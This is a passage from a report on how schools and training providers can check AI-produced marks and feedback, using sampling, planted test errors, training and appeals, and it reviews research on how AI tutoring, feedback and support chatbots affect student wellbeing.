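| Open a fifth, catch half the errors in them | 10% | 5.4 |
| Open a fifth, catch 90% of the errors in them | 18% | 4.9 |
| Open all of them, catch half the errors | 50% | 3.0 |
| Open a fifth, catch half, but use a tool with half the error rate | 10% | 2.7 |

Reading the same few messages more carefully helps very little. Switching to a more accurate tool helps slightly more than reading every message, and takes none of the tutor's time. A school should therefore compare tools on its own material before it draws up a reviewing rota. If staff carefully check 100 outputs and find five errors, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%, so small differences between tools may be due to chance.

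The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrong date matters less than bad advice about medication. It also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they "correct" something that was right. At the rates in the *EduPanel* study (44% of errors caught, 10% of correct ratings rejected), a reviewer of the 120 messages would object to two or three of the six wrong ones and about 11 of the 114 correct ones, so roughly four in five objections would be mistaken. Reviewers would be sensible to look up the fact or ask a colleague before changing anything important.

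### What a sample can and cannot find

One week's clean sample is very weak evidence that a chatbot is working well. Suppose a chatbot sends students 120 messages in a week, six of them wrong, and the head of maths reads 24 chosen at random. There is a 25% chance that the sample contains none of the six errors. If the head of maths notices only half the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to 53%.

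Repeating the sample over four weeks raises the chance of noticing at least one error to 92%, if the chatbot's error rate stays the same. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that a tool has a fault, but it does little to protect the students who received the wrong messages. When a sample reveals an error, someone needs to search the other messages for the same error and contact the students affected.

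Exam boards already check samples of teachers' marking for consistent faults. When teachers mark coursework, the board checks some of it and adjusts the school's marks if they are too strict or too generous, as Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains. This works when a department is always two marks too generous, but it would not correct a single essay on which a teacher had misread the total.

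Reviewers can find more errors if they check the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this by sending people the 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered 76 of them (62%) incorrectly, so its confidence was a useful guide to where people should look. A model can also be confident and wrong, which is a reason to keep part of the sample random. Only the random part gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

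No published trial appears to compare ways of sampling AI outputs in schools, so choosing a sample size takes arithmetic and judgement.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A school can measure its catch rate with a method that exam boards use to test human examiners. Before on-screen marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" with an examiner's other work without identifying them. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop for retraining, and the board may check their earlier marking.

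The test does no harm to the students whose answers become seeds, because they always receive the mark the senior examiners agreed, as *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains. A college could copy this to test how well tutors check AI-drafted feedback:

1. A subject lead writes 20 wrong drafts, based on errors the tool has really made.
2. A colleague confirms that each draft is wrong and that a tutor could tell from the information on the screen.
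3. The lead mixes the drafts with ordinary ones over several weeks, and tutors check them all as usual.
4. The lead takes out every planted draft before release, whether or not the tutor caught it, and sends the student a correct comment.
5. The lead counts how many the tutors caught.

The second step is important but easy to skip. The EduPanel study altered 34 ratings but had to discard eight because experts disagreed about the right answer or could not have found the error from the video alone. If the college kept such cases, it would blame its tutors for missing errors that were not clearly errors.

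If tutors catch 12 of the 20 errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 39% to 78% (calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). Of the six errors in the 120 messages, the college could then expect between 1.3 and 3.7 to get through. If the tutors had caught 60 out of 100, the interval would be much narrower, at about 50% to 69%. Even catching all 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of 84%, at which tutors would miss about one error in six.

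The result also depends on which errors the lead plants. EduPanel's experts caught 51% of the ratings that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Large errors are also easier to find, so a test full of them would overstate how well the team checks. The college should plant errors of the sizes and kinds it finds when it checks the tool itself, and report the catch rate for each kind.

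Staff should never plant errors in a live chatbot's messages to real students. They can use test accounts instead, or put invented conversations into the logs that reviewers read. If the test involves safeguarding alerts, everyone who might call a parent or the police has to know how to recognise a fictional student before acting.

#### Keeping the test fair to staff

The experts in EduPanel knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that researchers had planted errors. That is acceptable in a study whose participants can leave. A school that secretly tested its employees would probably lose their trust, so it should announce that planted errors will appear during the term without saying when. Some staff will then check more carefully than usual, but spreading the errors over a whole term makes this harder to keep up, so the results will be closer to everyday practice.

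Individual scores would mostly reflect luck. If a teacher catches three out of five planted errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from 23% to 88%, so they could be a very good reviewer or a very poor one. Combining the results to see which kinds of error the whole team missed is fairer and more useful.

Exam boards have some good habits for the follow-up, such as allowing for honest disagreement. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), an examiner marking an eight-mark question might be allowed to differ from the agreed mark by one. An examiner who falls outside the permitted range has to stop marking that question but may be able to continue with others. At the exam board WJEC, the examiner then discusses the problem with a team leader and marks some more answers before going back to live marking. Similarly, a teacher who keeps missing invented references could hand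 over that part of the checking for a week and practise with a librarian.

### Do reasons and confidence scores help reviewers?

Many tools give a reason for each mark or flag, but the evidence on whether this helps people spot mistakes is mostly discouraging. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective. An AI model offered suggestions that were right 80% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion by itself, with written reasons, with key words highlighted, or with both, and they also judged some examples without AI.

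On examples where the AI was wrong, the tutors made the wrong judgement 52% of the time without AI, 66% when they saw only its suggestion, and 75% when they also saw its reasons. Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased this over-reliance, but highlighting did not. Neither significantly affected overall accuracy, and both made judgements slower. The tutors spent about six seconds on each example with the suggestion alone and ten with reasons.

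The tutors also rejected many correct suggestions. Their average accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for people without tutoring experience. Always agreeing with the AI would have scored 80%, but it would also have let every error through. Experienced staff can therefore be both too trusting and too dismissive. Each person saw only four wrong suggestions per format, and judging a sentence of praise takes much less work than marking an essay, so the exact percentages may not apply to other checking tasks.

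*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a larger set of formats and found a similar result. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong.

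The explanation format that misleads people most may depend on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which people first disagreed with a wrong AI suggestion. Among those without AI experience, 73.3% switched to the wrong answer after seeing a written explanation. Among those with experience, bar charts were the most misleading, and 59% switched. A school could therefore choose an interface that its AI champion finds clear but that misleads less experienced colleagues.

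Links to sources have a better record than explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors and concludes that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. A history teacher can compare a quotation with the page it came from in a few seconds, but a fluent paragraph about why the quotation is relevant doesn't help the teacher check it.

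Hiding the AI's answer can also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw the model's two most likely answers did much better on questions the model had got right, but no better on those it had got wrong. Participants who worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance, but they also lost most of the benefit when the model was right. For marks, a college could send essays on which the AI has low confidence to a second marker, without showing that marker the AI's mark. For feedback, where staff need to see the AI's draft, the tool should at least leave the final comment empty. The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial told Lu and colleagues that they liked having no suggestion adopted by default.

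### What is known about training reviewers

General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who had not seen it. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study of three kinds of task, this helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The reviewers call the evidence limited, and none of it comes from schools.

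Schools can write these descriptions themselves. A maths department might tell its staff that a tool often accepts faulty reasoning when the final answer is right, and show three examples from last term. This takes one page and ten minutes of a meeting. The school also has to update the description when the tool changes, because a list of last year's weaknesses could lead teachers to check for the wrong problems.

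Subject expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. A teacher might come to trust a new marking tool in the same way after a good first month.

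Exam boards again offer the nearest model for a full training programme. *Online standardisation* describes how examiners first read the mark scheme alongside real papers. They then practise on answers for which they can see the agreed mark and the reasons for it, and finally mark a set that determines whether they can start. Most said they were happy doing this online, though that doesn't show how accurately they marked. A school could use the same sequence with AI outputs. Staff would study some known errors, practise finding others with immediate answers, then check a mixed set before taking responsibility for real outputs. It is not known whether this would raise the catch rate, but the school could find out by planting errors before and after the training.

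### Records, and a way for students to contest a result

For each output that matters, the school should record what the AI produced, what the reviewer decided, a short reason, the date and the version of the tool. Reviewers can pick the reason from a menu, with options such as "wrong fact" or "too harsh". They should sometimes have to give a reason for agreeing with the AI too, so that accepting its output is not always the easier choice.

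These records are useful if someone reads them. A monthly review might show that teachers keep correcting the same error, which the supplier could fix, or that corrections stopped in November. The tool may have improved, or the teachers may have stopped checking. Planting a few errors to see whether teachers catch them would help the school tell which. The school should also decide in advance what would make it suspend a tool, as exam boards do for suspending examiners. Otherwise it will have to decide during a crisis, under pressure from the supplier and after paying for the contract.

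Students can find errors that no reviewer would notice, since they know what they meant and what they did. To contest a result, they need to know that AI contributed to it, and they need a named contact, access to the evidence, and a deadline for the answer. The contact must be able to change the result and should not be the person who approved it. While the case is open, the school should suspend any penalty it safely can.

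Suppose a student contests an AI-assisted mark because the feedback criticises the lack of a graph, although there is one on page four. A second teacher opens the original file, sees the graph and raises the mark. The software may also have ignored graphs in other students' work. The school should look for those cases without waiting for more complaints, because some students will assume their mark was fair.

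Appeals cannot replace the other checks, because they seldom expose marks that are too high. Few appeals may mean only that students do not know how to make one.

### A training provider with five staff

A small training provider has no ethics committee, and its manager may also be its AI lead, data protection contact and safeguarding lead. There is little research on the sector. None of the 21 organisations in Ofsted's research was an independent training provider, though several were colleges that teach vocational courses.

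Checking is also harder when the evidence is varied. In *AI in Assessment*, Ravindran writes that apprenticeships are moving towards continuous assessment based on written answers, observations and portfolios, which makes consistency harder and quality assurance more expensive. She co-founded a company that sells AI assessment and sees AI as increasingly necessary for this work, but she warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process can create a false sense of assurance.

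A hypothetical training provider has 90 apprentices in adult care. Its staff are a manager, three assessors who visit workplaces, and an internal quality assurer who checks a sample of the assessors' decisions. The assessors record their observations on a phone. AI software summarises each recording, suggests which criteria the apprentice has met and drafts feedback.

In one AI summary, an apprentice checked a resident's care plan before giving medication. In the recording, the apprentice only said that she would normally check it. The assessor was in the room, so she has a good chance of noticing the error if she reads the summary that day rather than three weeks later. The quality assurer was not there, and if she sees only the summary and the assessor's approval, she cannot detect the error because the two will agree.

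The quality assurer therefore needs the original recording and should start from it. She could listen to the relevant two minutes and decide which criteria the evidence meets before opening the summary and the assessor's decision. The assessor can also protect her own judgement by noting her decision before she leaves the workplace, when the software has not yet suggested anything. In regulated qualifications, Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker applies to both.

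With four pieces of evidence per apprentice each month, the assessors make 360 decisions. Suppose the quality assurer has time to check 36. She might choose 24 where errors seem most likely, such as new units, poor recordings and cases in which the assessor and the software disagreed, and pick the other 12 at random. If 3% of the decisions are wrong, or about 11 a month, the random 12 will usually contain none of them. Over a year she would check 144 random decisions, which should include about four wrong ones, enough to suggest a problem but too few to measure the error rate precisely.

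She could get an answer faster by planting errors. Over a term, she could write seven false summaries for each assessor, using invented apprentices and recordings that she and the manager had acted out. The total of 21 would be about as many as in the college's test. In a team of three, everybody will guess who missed what, so she should discuss only the kinds of error and include some that she missed herself. If writing 21 summaries is too much work, the team could judge the same six together at a regular meeting. Assessors who know they are being tested will probably catch more errors than on a normal day, but they will still learn what to look for.

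A small provider may also have nobody independent to hear an appeal. Its quality assurer can usually do it, unless she has already checked the decision. In that case, the provider could ask to borrow a neighbouring provider's quality assurer for an hour and lend its own in return later. Apprentices should be able to start an appeal by text message, since they may be at work whenever the office is open.

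The provider does not have to use the software for everything it can do. For giving medication, where a wrong decision could put a resident in danger, the assessor has to watch the apprentice and make up her own mind in any case. A suggested judgement would save her perhaps a minute, so the provider could switch off suggestions for that unit.

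## Learner wellbeing when AI is used for teaching, feedback and marking

To find out how AI affects students' wellbeing, researchers have to ask the students, and few strong studies have done so. A reviewer checking AI output for mistakes would not notice that an error-free worksheet bored the class, or that a student who found a chatbot's comments useful still wished a teacher had read the essay.

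### How many studies have measured wellbeing

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) examined 818 papers relevant to AI in schools for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Only 20 provided strong evidence of cause and effect, and only three of those measured social or emotional outcomes. The researchers described AI's effect on students' emotional and social development as "largely unexamined".

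In November 2026, an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the totals to 52 strong studies, 11 of them with social or emotional outcomes. These outcomes go beyond wellbeing to include skills such as empathy and self-regulation. Two of the new trials tested apps built for wellbeing or companionship rather than learning. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects students socially or emotionally.

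The Stanford collection consists mostly of preprints, so it may miss studies published only in journals. Some of the anxiety research described below comes from outside the collection.

### What three large tutoring trials measured

Three large trials published in 2026 gave students AI tutors as part of their ordinary courses. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* covers 1,763 students aged 13 or over in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates at a US university. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

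| Trial | Effect on attainment | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Maths scores rose by 0.26 SD | Time spent with the tutor, and teachers' impressions |
| Tennessee | Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Practice time and messages to the tutor |
| US university | Grades fell by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course | Participation on the online learning platform fell by 0.90 SD |

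None of these results measures how students felt. The Sierra Leone trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), lists maths achievement as the only outcome.

In focus groups after that trial, teachers said children rushed to class and students in the comparison classes asked to join in. These accounts are encouraging but second-hand. The students were also using tablets or computers that other classes did not have, and nine weeks is too short to tell whether the excitement would last.

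The fall in participation at the US university is harder to interpret. Students who log in less may have lost interest, or they may get what they need from the tutor and leave sooner. The lower grades make the second explanation less reassuring, but they do not show that the students were unhappy.

### Students' motivation when their teachers use AI

The best evidence on motivation comes from a trial reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth. They randomly assigned 193 teachers in a chain of private schools in Turkey to receive an AI teaching assistant or to carry on as usual. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 and covered 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, aged roughly 10 to 18. Teachers used the assistant mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

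Students whose teachers had the AI assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in learning for its own sake) was 0.11 standard deviations lower, a small effect that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The drop was larger when the teacher already used AI heavily.

Walker and colleagues note that nobody told the students their teachers were using AI. Some may have guessed, but dislike of the "AI" label is unlikely to explain the whole result.

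The harm was greatest among students whose teachers had a record of weaker results. Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that these students' confidence fell by 0.183 SD and their exam performance by 0.129 SD. Across all students, confidence also fell, though the evidence was less certain, and exam results did not change significantly. Subgroup findings are more likely to be chance results than whole-sample findings, so the result for students of weaker teachers needs to be replicated.

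Sungu suspects that teachers used AI material with little revision and lost their "personal voice", according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers typically sent the trial's AI assistant only two prompts per conversation. This is limited evidence of careless checking, because a teacher could have rewritten a worksheet afterwards in a word processor, which the chat log would not record. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, so the trial did not compare teaching with AI to teaching without it.

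If Sungu is right, checking for errors would not restore students' interest, because a history handout can have every date correct and still be dull. To protect motivation, teachers would have to adapt the material, perhaps by adding a story about the students' town, and this would use some of the time that AI saved.

### Mood and motivation when students get AI feedback

Results are mostly more favourable when students receive help directly from AI. Walker and colleagues summarise two German trials of essay feedback by Meyer and colleagues, a German physics study by Becker and colleagues, and a Taiwanese trial by Kao and colleagues. Walker and colleagues' summary gives the direction of the effects on students' feelings but not their size.

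| Study | Students | What it compared | How students responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer (2024) | 459 in grade 10 | AI feedback or none, in a 90-minute lesson | More motivation and positive emotion with AI |
| Meyer (2026) | 391 in grades 10 and 11 | Feedback from a teacher, or from AI at once or after a delay | Found immediate AI feedback more useful and motivating |
| Becker (2025) | 273 in grade 9 | A chatbot, hints in stages, or a textbook page | More enjoyment and hope with the chatbot or the hints |
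| Kao (2025) | 90 in grade 10 | Questions from a chatbot, feedback from classmates, or neither | More engagement and belief in their own ability with the chatbot |

Two studies support giving students more help, but they don't show that the help needs to come from AI. The first Meyer trial compared AI feedback with no feedback, so students may simply have liked getting help. In Becker's study, hints that involved no chatbot also improved students' mood.

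Meyer's second trial is more informative because it included teachers' feedback. Students found immediate AI feedback more motivating, but they did not spend longer revising or change more, and their revised essays were no better. Since the trial also included delayed AI feedback, the result suggests that students found the immediate feedback more motivating partly because it was fast.

*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) also compared feedback from AI and educators in an online experiment with 197 US college students. The students rated the AI feedback as clearer and more motivating, and learned about as much from it. But the AI wrote personalised comments with slides and optional audio, while the educators' comments were fixed in advance. The students might have responded differently to a teacher who had read their answers.

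#### Hints that encourage and frustrate

A tutor that withholds the answer can make a student feel capable or frustrated. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students either an immediate answer with an explanation, or encouragement and hints first. The students who got hints felt more encouraged and independent, but they also found the work more mentally demanding, resubmitted answers more often and scored lower on the final test.

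In the Eedi trial, tutors said that LearnLM's repeated questions frustrated students. However, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports only 27 survey responses from the 165 students who took part. The tutors' comments are good evidence that some students became frustrated, but the trial cannot show how many.

### How far to trust an average of 71 studies

A University of Alabama meta-analysis of 71 studies found that generative AI moderately improved students' motivation and engagement, according to a researcher writing in Stuff (2025). The gains were larger when students used the tools consistently over time, and teachers' support also helped.

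The researcher adds that more than 50 of the 71 studies had no clear theory of motivation, and that some used weak or inappropriate methods. Without such a theory, a questionnaire may record enjoyment of an easier task as interest in the subject. A student who likes finishing an essay in ten minutes would then look more motivated to write.

Small trials can also inflate an average. For example, *Yapay Zekâ Destekli Öğrenmenin Öğrenci Motivasyonuna Etkisi*, a four-week Turkish study of 60 seventh-grade pupils, found that AI-supported materials and feedback significantly increased motivation. With two groups of 30, a simple comparison of final scores is statistically significant only if the difference is at least:

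2.00 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.52 SD

That is nearly five times the effect Sungu and colleagues detected. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, as the Turkish study did, lowers the threshold for detecting an effect. But small trials still reach significance mostly when they happen to find a large effect, and journals are more likely to publish those than trials that find no significant effect, so an average of published results will be too high.

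The Stanford team was more selective, and only 32 of the 97 studies it reviewed for the update met the standard for strong evidence. A meta-analysis with a lower standard could include many of the other 65, but combining them would not correct faults they share, such as comparing a new AI tool with no help.

### Anxiety and fear of judgement

Only one of the 52 strong studies, a trial of a wellbeing app, reports a result for anxiety. Research on AI feedback and anxiety comes largely from language teaching, where students may worry about looking foolish. A student can get private, immediate feedback on a clumsy paragraph from software and correct the worst mistakes before the teacher sees it.

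*Human, AI, and Combined Corrective Feedback in EFL Writing* compared three kinds of feedback given to Iranian learners of English. All three groups improved, and those who received both human and AI feedback improved most. In focus groups, 30 learners associated AI feedback with less anxiety, and combined feedback with greater clarity and confidence. Borchers and colleagues cite a similar comparison in which combined feedback reduced anxiety and increased confidence.

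These findings are a reason to be hopeful about combining AI with a teacher, but the studies did not test human oversight. A learner who receives two sets of comments gets more help, which could improve confidence even if neither the teacher nor the AI checks the other's work. The Iranian findings on anxiety come from interviews, so they do not show how much anxiety fell.

Having teachers check AI feedback could remove some of its benefit. If students are less anxious because nobody is watching, telling them that a teacher will read every draft might make them anxious again. They would also have to wait for feedback if a teacher had to approve each comment. A college could reasonably keep early drafts private, apart from safety alerts, and have the teacher respond to a later one. The teacher would then miss some of the AI's bad advice, so this suits practice work better than assessed coursework.

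AI can also worry learners. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) measured this in 109 secondary students on an anxiety scale that normally runs from 1 to 7. Anxiety about learning to use AI averaged 3.09, while fear that AI would "make us even lazier" averaged 4.46. Fear of being falsely accused of cheating is a separate worry, which friendly feedback from a chatbot would do little to relieve.

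### Does cognitive offloading erode confidence?

Students who rely on AI to think for them may come to doubt that they can manage without it. The evidence that this reliance harms learning is fairly strong. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which about 1,000 Turkish high school students practised maths with or without AI. Those with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Atagün reports in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) draws on a trial of this kind in its warning about outsourcing mental effort.

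The Stanford update also describes a trial with 85 Brazilian business students. Those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the rest, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Neither trial's summary gives results for confidence.

Offloading work to AI may make students too confident in the short run. In an English trial with 344 Year 10 students, those who used only a chatbot to study two texts understood and remembered less than those who took notes. Yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI products to schools, also warns in a research review that students can overestimate how well they have mastered a skill.

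AI use may affect a student's wellbeing most when the student later has to work without it. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for every maths exercise and feels ready for the exam, then cannot start the first question. A questionnaire the week before the exam would show high confidence, and one the week after might show low confidence. Researchers would need both to tell whether relying on the chatbot erodes confidence or only makes it less accurate.

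Increased confidence can be justified. In Kao's trial, a chatbot asked students questions and gave them feedback as they worked. These students became more confident and also scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both comparison groups, so their confidence may have reflected what they had learned.

### Belonging and contact with teachers

Even less is known about belonging. The only result on this among the 52 strong studies comes from the wellbeing app, so the effect of ordinary teaching with AI on belonging has to be inferred from research on related outcomes.

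A teacher who reads an essay learns something about the student, and the comments show the student that somebody has paid attention. Such attention may matter for mental health. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites an 18-month study that linked teachers' support for adolescents' autonomy, such as giving them choices and listening to their views, to lower anxiety and depression. If AI left students with less of that support, their wellbeing could suffer, but a teacher who saves an hour on feedback by using AI could spend it talking with students.

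A study in the Stanford review shows why it matters what the AI replaces. Gardella and colleagues asked 22 programmers at a US university to work with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. Copilot reduced their workload, but working with a person produced more positive emotional experiences. The sample was tiny, and working with a fellow student is different from being taught.

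Demszky and colleagues (2023) instead used AI to analyse lessons and advise 414 online instructors on how to build on students' ideas. The instructors did this 10% more often and talked 5% less. Students, who were still taught by a person, had a better experience of the programme. However, students can have a good experience of an online course without feeling that they belong there.

### How students react when they learn that feedback came from AI

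In a large study cited by Borchers and colleagues, students rated AI feedback as less credible and lower in quality than equivalent human feedback once they knew the source.

The label may have less effect on what students do. In an experiment by Morris and Maes, which Walker and colleagues summarise, 148 adults completed a coding tutorial and received AI-written feedback. Participants who were told that the feedback came from a person engaged somewhat more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

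Participants who doubted that a person had written the feedback tended to disengage and write less complex code. People who were already losing interest may have been more suspicious, so the doubt did not necessarily cause the disengagement. The finding is still a reason for teachers not to sign AI comments they have not read, because a student who suspects this may distrust both the comment and the teacher.

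#### Whether a teacher's involvement helps

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) compared feedback that university teaching assistants wrote with and without access to optional AI drafts. Students rated the two kinds as almost equally useful. In interviews, they found it difficult to tell which feedback had involved AI, and they preferred human oversight of its use. Students chose which comments to rate, so the ratings may not represent everyone's experience.

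The largest test of adding human graders to automated feedback predates ChatGPT. Ferman and colleagues (2021) studied about 19,000 students in 178 public schools in Brazil over a school year. Students received writing feedback from software alone, from software and human graders, or from neither. They thought the feedback was better when graders were involved, but adding graders did not improve their essay scores any further.

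The students evidently valued something that the scores did not capture, perhaps more relevant comments or just knowing that a person had read their work. A school that looked only at the scores would miss this and might conclude that the graders were a waste of money. The trial measured what students thought of the feedback, so it does not show whether they were also less anxious or felt more connected to school.

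These studies concern feedback, and there is less evidence about marks. Wonkhe reported that many students object to AI marking in principle. Yet in the trial by Heinrich and colleagues, students rarely asked for a regrade, though this does not prove that they felt fairly treated.

### Has anyone tested whether human oversight improves wellbeing?

None of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues summarised varied how carefully a person checked AI output and then measured students' wellbeing. Such a study may exist outside their collection.

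None of these four studies tested whether human review of AI feedback affects learners' wellbeing. The Brazilian trial comes closest, because it compared automated feedback with and without human graders, but it measured only essay scores and students' opinions of the feedback. The Iranian study included a combined group, but the graders and the software gave feedback side by side. The Eedi and FeedbackWriter trials had no group that received unreviewed AI drafts.

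The belief that human oversight protects wellbeing therefore rests mostly on reasoning. The reasoning is strong for a message that insults a student or encourages self-harm, because a reviewer who stops the message prevents the harm. It is much weaker for motivation. In the Turkish schools, teachers could change anything the AI produced before students saw it, but students' interest still fell.

### Younger children, disabled students and adult learners

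Most of these findings come from teenagers and undergraduates. Sungu's trial included students aged from about ten to 18, but the published effect on motivation is an average across all ages, so it could be larger or smaller for the youngest.

Fütterer and colleagues ran a trial with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, aged roughly 12 to 15. Adding motivational or study-strategy prompts to a chatbot did not significantly increase the students' interest or effort compared with standard ChatGPT. The study-strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them. Features that sound supportive to adult designers may therefore do little for students of this age.

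Microsoft reports that generative AI can be an effective learning resource for disabled students, but this finding is about learning rather than wellbeing. A class average can also hide opposite reactions. A student who stammers might find it a relief to ask questions by text, while a blind student might find the same chatbot exhausting if it does not work properly with a screen reader. A college would need to ask both students how the chatbot affects them.

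The adults in Morris and Maes's experiment were learning to code, so they are the closest match in the Stanford review to vocational learners. But they were paid online workers who would never meet whoever wrote their feedback. An apprentice may see an assessor only once a month, and might feel the loss much more if AI comments replaced part of that visit.

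## Learner wellbeing when AI is used for company or emotional support

Students also turn to AI when they are lonely, anxious or upset. Randomised trials of this use have measured wellbeing as the main outcome, but most involved university students and apps built for mental health, whereas many teenagers use ChatGPT.

### Which products schools supply, permit or merely encounter

| Product | Examples | How a student usually gets it |
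|---|---|---|
| App built for mental health | Alongside, Sonar, Wysa | The school supplies it, or the student downloads it |
| General chatbot | ChatGPT, Gemini | The school permits it for classwork, or the student has it at home |
| Companion character, which plays a friend or partner | Character.AI | The student finds it without the school |

Schools supply only some of the apps in the first row. The chatbot Alongside is in about 200 schools in 19 US states, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an assessment done with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people in nine states. Wysa sells one version to schools and health services, mainly in the UK, and offers another that anyone can download.

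If a school permits a chatbot for essays, pupils can also start using it for emotional support, even though nobody planned this. Education Week reported on a lawsuit alleging that a 13-year-old used Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook and got problematic replies about her mental health. Schools seldom choose AI companion characters, but staff may hear about them from pupils.

### How many teenagers use AI for support

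Estimates of AI use for company or emotional support range from about one in ten to three in four. The US broadcaster KJZZ (2026) cites a study from autumn 2025 in which about one in eight adolescents had asked a chatbot for mental health guidance, two-thirds of them at least monthly. In *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning*, Vilcarino (2026) reports a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in which 10% used AI daily or weekly to talk through something emotional or for mental health support. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reports that three in ten teenagers have used an AI mental health app. Slides published by CAIML give a figure of 75% for companionship and emotional support combined.

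The highest figure probably includes a lot of idle chat with fictional characters, so the lower figures better indicate how many teenagers rely on AI when something is wrong.

Vilcarino also reports on young people who used AI to deal with mental health problems. Of these, 69% said it helped and 59% said it had encouraged them to seek professional help or a crisis service, but 37% used AI without any professional help. They were also more likely than others to face barriers to good care, so without a chatbot some of them may have had no help.

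### The Flourish trial

Flourish is a phone app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks students how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app with 486 undergraduates at two US universities and a community college in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned students to spend six weeks either with the app, which they were asked to use at least two days a week, or without it.

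By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotion. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotion.

Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but only slightly more in the group with the Flourish app. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed the whole fall to the app.

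The evidence for most of these benefits is weak. For six wellbeing outcomes, the p-value (the chance of a trend at least that strong if the app did nothing) was between 0.02 and 0.05. The researchers tested eight main wellbeing outcomes, and correcting for this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by eight gives about 0.006. None of the six p-values is below that. The correction is harsh because the outcomes overlap, and the difference in positive emotion at week six would still be significant under it. Nearly all the outcomes also moved in the right direction, which counts in the app's favour.

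About 66% of students completed all four surveys. Drop-out was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the results. But the students without the app received nothing new, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something meant to help. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

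### The trial in Israel

The larger trial tested Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. They published the results as *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026.

On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai users improved by 2.17 points more than people in group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than people on the waiting list. They also did better than the waiting-list group by 1.99 points on a 27-point depression scale and by 9.16 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

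A second report, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), covers 977 students under the same trial registration and gives the anxiety scores before and after:

| Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
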